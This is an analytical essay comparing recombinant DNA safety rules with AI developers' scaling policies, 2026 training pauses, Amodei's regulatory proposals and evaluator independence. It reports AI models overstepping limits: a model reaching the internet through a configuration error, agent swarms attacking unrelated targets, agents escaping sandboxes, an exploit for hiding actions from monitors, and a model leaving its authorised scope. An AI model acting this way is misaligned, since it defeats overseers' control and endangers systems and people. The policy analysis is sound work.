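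The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed laboratory with airlocks). They also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, based on how poorly the host bacteria survived outside the laboratory. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive in nature. Experiments with primate DNA needed P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because such DNA was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. DNA from most invertebrates needed only P2 with EK1. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

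Nobody had measured these risks in 1976. The next year, specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not become an epidemic disease. Government researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria rarely or never infected mice, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

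The early caution hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined the work. Genentech, a new company, succeeded first by using chemically synthesised DNA, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. The guidelines also applied only to researchers with federal funding, though most companies followed them voluntarily.

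Three conditions helped this system work. Scientists could test the feared harm directly in mice, the danger did not double during the tests, and the NIH could amend its guidelines without asking Congress. AI developers have only the third advantage, since they can rewrite their own policies at any time.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, called the AI versions "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, it will release the model only with safeguards that reliably prevent this. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) concedes that these commitments are often vague and poorly justified. A nuclear power operator would not accept a risk assessment of that quality. But mature methods could take decades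 to develop, so he recommends that companies treat the commitments like early versions of a product, testing and revising them. He suggests that critics ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves its open questions.

Frequent revision is a sensible way to improve a test, but it is riskier for a promise, because a company most wants to revise a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

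Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company modelled the policy's numbered safety levels on the biosafety levels that grew out of P1 to P4. Higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and model theft. Anthropic promised to test models during training each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch later improvements. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows fourfold in about six and a half months. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind.

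In May 2025, Anthropic applied the policy's third level of protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or similar weapons. It did not wait for proof that the model had passed the threshold. The company had in effect adopted a precautionary rule about evidence, though it still sold the model.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead published plans for improving safety and periodic reports on risk. The old pledge was unconditional, and competition made it hard to keep. The new version may be a more honest statement of what the company would do, but it provides the least restraint in a close race,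 when developers are most tempted to hurry.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, uses two main capability thresholds. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is rated Critical if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development. For example, a model would be rated Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help.

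OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber risk on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would have grown about 3.4-fold in those seven months. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and Reuters reported that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It later limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The Critical threshold therefore changed the company's conduct, but the general release began two days after the rating, so outsiders had little time to check whether the safeguards were adequate.

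### Restraint in 2026

Most of the larger pauses in 2026 followed an incident rather than a capability trigger. The table draws on the companies' announcements and press reports.

| Month | Company | What it held back | Preceding event | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training by trial and reward for models it planned to release | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Break-ins during its own tests | Several weeks |
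| September | OpenAI | Training and most other use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | None | At least six weeks |

In OpenAI's September case, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*,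 OpenAI acknowledged that some of these flaws had let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet, but said it had found no easy way for them to do so unnoticed.

So the 11 days led OpenAI to make repairs it would otherwise have made later or not at all. Outsiders could not fully check these repairs. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

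GPT-6.1 Astra shows a gap in rules based on capability alone. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a fault in behaviour that a more capable model may or may not have, and the usual capability thresholds don't cover it. OpenAI decided not to release the model, which suggests that companies can stop a launch for reasons no trigger covers, though it later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

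Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei saying that no security incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Capability that doubles every four months grows by about 27 percent in six weeks and about 6 percent in 11 days. These figures may overstate what the companies gave up, since they could continue other research in the meantime.

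Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. False statements to investors carry legal penalties, so the company probably did delay something. The prospectus doesn't show how much the delay slowed the company, which released new models on 9 November.

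### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's 2026 essays apply the same staged reasoning to law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, explains why Anthropic had previously asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy. A company following a fixed list of safety requirements was likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that mattered very little, while discovering large risks that the list had left out. Disclosure would produce the evidence needed for better rules.

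By June he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding flaws in software. He proposed a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses for aircraft. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Stricter control might follow if AI later resembled weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he warned against acting before the evidence supported it.

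Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow capability growth itself, for two reasons. He argued that progress had sped up since the summer because AI was helping to build AI, and that during the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

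He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted the first proposal alone. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that cooperation with China would have four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

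The essay links its aim to an open letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*, and distinguishes it from the 2023 letter that asked for a pause of at least six months. Amodei thinks the 2023 request made little sense, because models then couldn't deceive or act coherently enough to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Bostrom argues for getting close to the goal quickly and then pausing for the same reason. Amodei estimates that spending an extra year or two on safety research now could greatly reduce the risk. But he gives no measurement of how fast that research proceeds, which in Bostrom's model determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

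In late November, Amodei (2026) called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks when they began training a model or using it internally, because a system can break into other computers or speed up research before anyone sells it. Regulators could block training as well as release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no figures.

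He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If all three had counted as much more capable, a 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of most of the work on the other two, while a 14-day wait would have had little effect.

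### What governments did

President Donald Trump refused to slow down. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts his view that the only control the industry needed was a strong and smart president, and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The Chinese response was also hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's development.

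On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee on its board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its practical value is that customers and investors can ask whether each company meets a common standard. It contains no trigger at which a company must stop.

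State laws are enforceable but less demanding. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Amodei groups all three as transparency laws. California's legislature removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. Developers that break SB 53 face fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the large companies the law mainly covers.

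A disclosure law also lets companies write their own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. He doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a less committed company couldn't easily game. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further, and Mowshowitz agrees.

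Federal law could change after the November elections. The Democrats' gains may bring tougher scrutiny, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

### Tests that run out

A rule triggered by a capability threshold depends on a test that can show whether a model has passed it, and METR's longest tasks have become too short to measure the strongest models reliably. When a company can't tell from a test whether a model has passed the threshold, it can assume that the model has, as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI did in February 2026. This is safe as long as the company can tolerate the precaution. If the precaution were a halt to development, the company would have to stop every time a test was inconclusive, and its managers would have a strong reason to interpret the results as showing that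 the model was below the threshold.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed setting limits on AI development based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Unlike a test, perplexity has no hardest question, so it can still track progress after models have mastered the existing tests. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could monitor and understand AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

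OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki expects unknown new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, and Pachocki's range corresponds to about 2.0.

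Exame points out that laboratories use different data, so their figures are not comparable, and that training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. The second problem is serious because most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from training for reasoning, which a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed. Combining several measurements, as Pachocki plans, is therefore essential, but each extra one needs its own threshold and gives developers more to disagree about.

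### Developers who judge themselves

One warning threshold in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report concerned whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

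METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. After the later investigation, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and took the evidence to mean that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes her.

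The trivial difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a threshold turns it into a yes or a no, and because the company with an interest in the answer chose how to round. METR's later estimate doesn't settle whether the speedup reached 2, because its confidence interval runs from below 2 to well above it. A rule triggered when the top of the interval passed 2 would have applied already, but one triggered when the bottom passed 2 would not. A regulator could remove much of this discretion by specifying in advance which end of the interval counts.

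Anthropic also had the right to redact what METR published. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to speed up too. That is a real danger, but a government inspector bound to secrecy could have seen the evidence without publishing it.

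Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, and that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. A firm with a billion-dollar contract would face more pressure to stay quiet, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

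Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition encourages recklessness, and concludes that the head of the leading company should not set the pace of the race. Amodei accepts part of this, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### Competition

Financial Express asks which company will slow down first if each would prefer that all of them did. The answer depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down, and the outcomes have the following values for the company making the choice.

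| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if winning is worth little | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if winning is worth a lot | 5 | 2 |

If winning is worth little, a company should slow down when it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Outside evaluators can give it that confidence, so a voluntary agreement might hold. If winning is worth a lot, racing is better whatever the rival does. Evaluators would then only reveal who had cheated, so the agreement would need a penalty for cheating.

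The New Indian Express describes a similar model in a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In that model, when the leader wants to pause and the country behind wants to catch up, the follower stops racing once it fears a catastrophe more, but not when its chips are cut off. The newspaper notes that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chip controls and one sentence to sharing incident data with China. Amodei could answer that chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead, which gives American companies time to slow down, whatever China intends.

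Events in 2026 do not show clearly which game the companies are playing. OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators within days. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company, though funds had to buy the stock that day because an index was adding it. But Musk, while supporting Amodei, said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address dangers from models that companies use internally.

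An agreement between countries would be harder to check. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed underground tests, because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Amodei would base a limit on self-improvement on the Cold War agreement that capped missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express objects that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside could tell the difference, but neither the United States nor China has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

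### The suspicion of a cartel

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers would pay more, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks much the same. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that such deals could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. An existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection. Amodei has asked for a waiver. The former Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin suggested a presidential working group in which competitors could meet without breaking the law, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*.

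The American Conservative argues that regulation would create a cartel by imposing burdens only large companies can afford. That depends on the rule. An expensive test costs a large developer and a small one about the same, so it is a heavier burden for the small one. A limit on capability restrains whoever is in front and lets the others catch up, which a dominant company should not want, although an agreed slowdown would also spare the leaders some of the enormous expense of racing each other. Amodei's proposed law covers only frontier companies, but a start-up that reached the frontier would face the law's full costs at once.

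A rule may be good even if the motives behind it are suspect. The Irish Times finds the suspicions reasonable but adds that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power stations, which also have large incumbents. The risk of a cartel is a stronger argument against private agreements than against a public law, because legislators can set the limits openly, exempt small firms and repeal the law if prices rise.

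### How a rule relaxes

The recombinant DNA guidelines and Anthropic's policy both became less strict, for different reasons. The NIH relaxed its rules after experiments showed that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because rivals were not bound by anything similar, and it did so while its models were still becoming more capable.

A rule can also stay strict after the reason for it has gone. Amodei complains in his June essay that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. If AI produces better candidates, that assumption will delay useful medicines. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer simulations in place of some animal and human tests. This is an if-then commitment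 that loosens a rule, rather than tightening it, in response to a measured result.

His proposals for AI itself are less precise about this. An agency could extend the 60 to 90 days, and a capability threshold would apply until safety had improved enough, but he does not say how anyone would know that it had. Pachocki's version does suggest milestones for lifting the restriction, such as finding an alternative to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

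Rules would be harder to relax for AI than for recombinant DNA, because a harmless strain of bacteria stays harmless, while tests of one AI model provide little evidence about a successor several times as capable. Lawmakers could therefore make relaxing a restriction depend on a safety method that has worked across several generations of models, and let the restriction lapse on a fixed date unless the agency publishes new evidence for keeping it. A lapse date would be dangerous if the agency lacked the staff to renew a necessary rule in time. The opposite danger is that lawmakers write permanent rules in a panic, and it is greatest after a disaster. The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill warned in September that a lack of safeguards now makes such an overreaction more likely.
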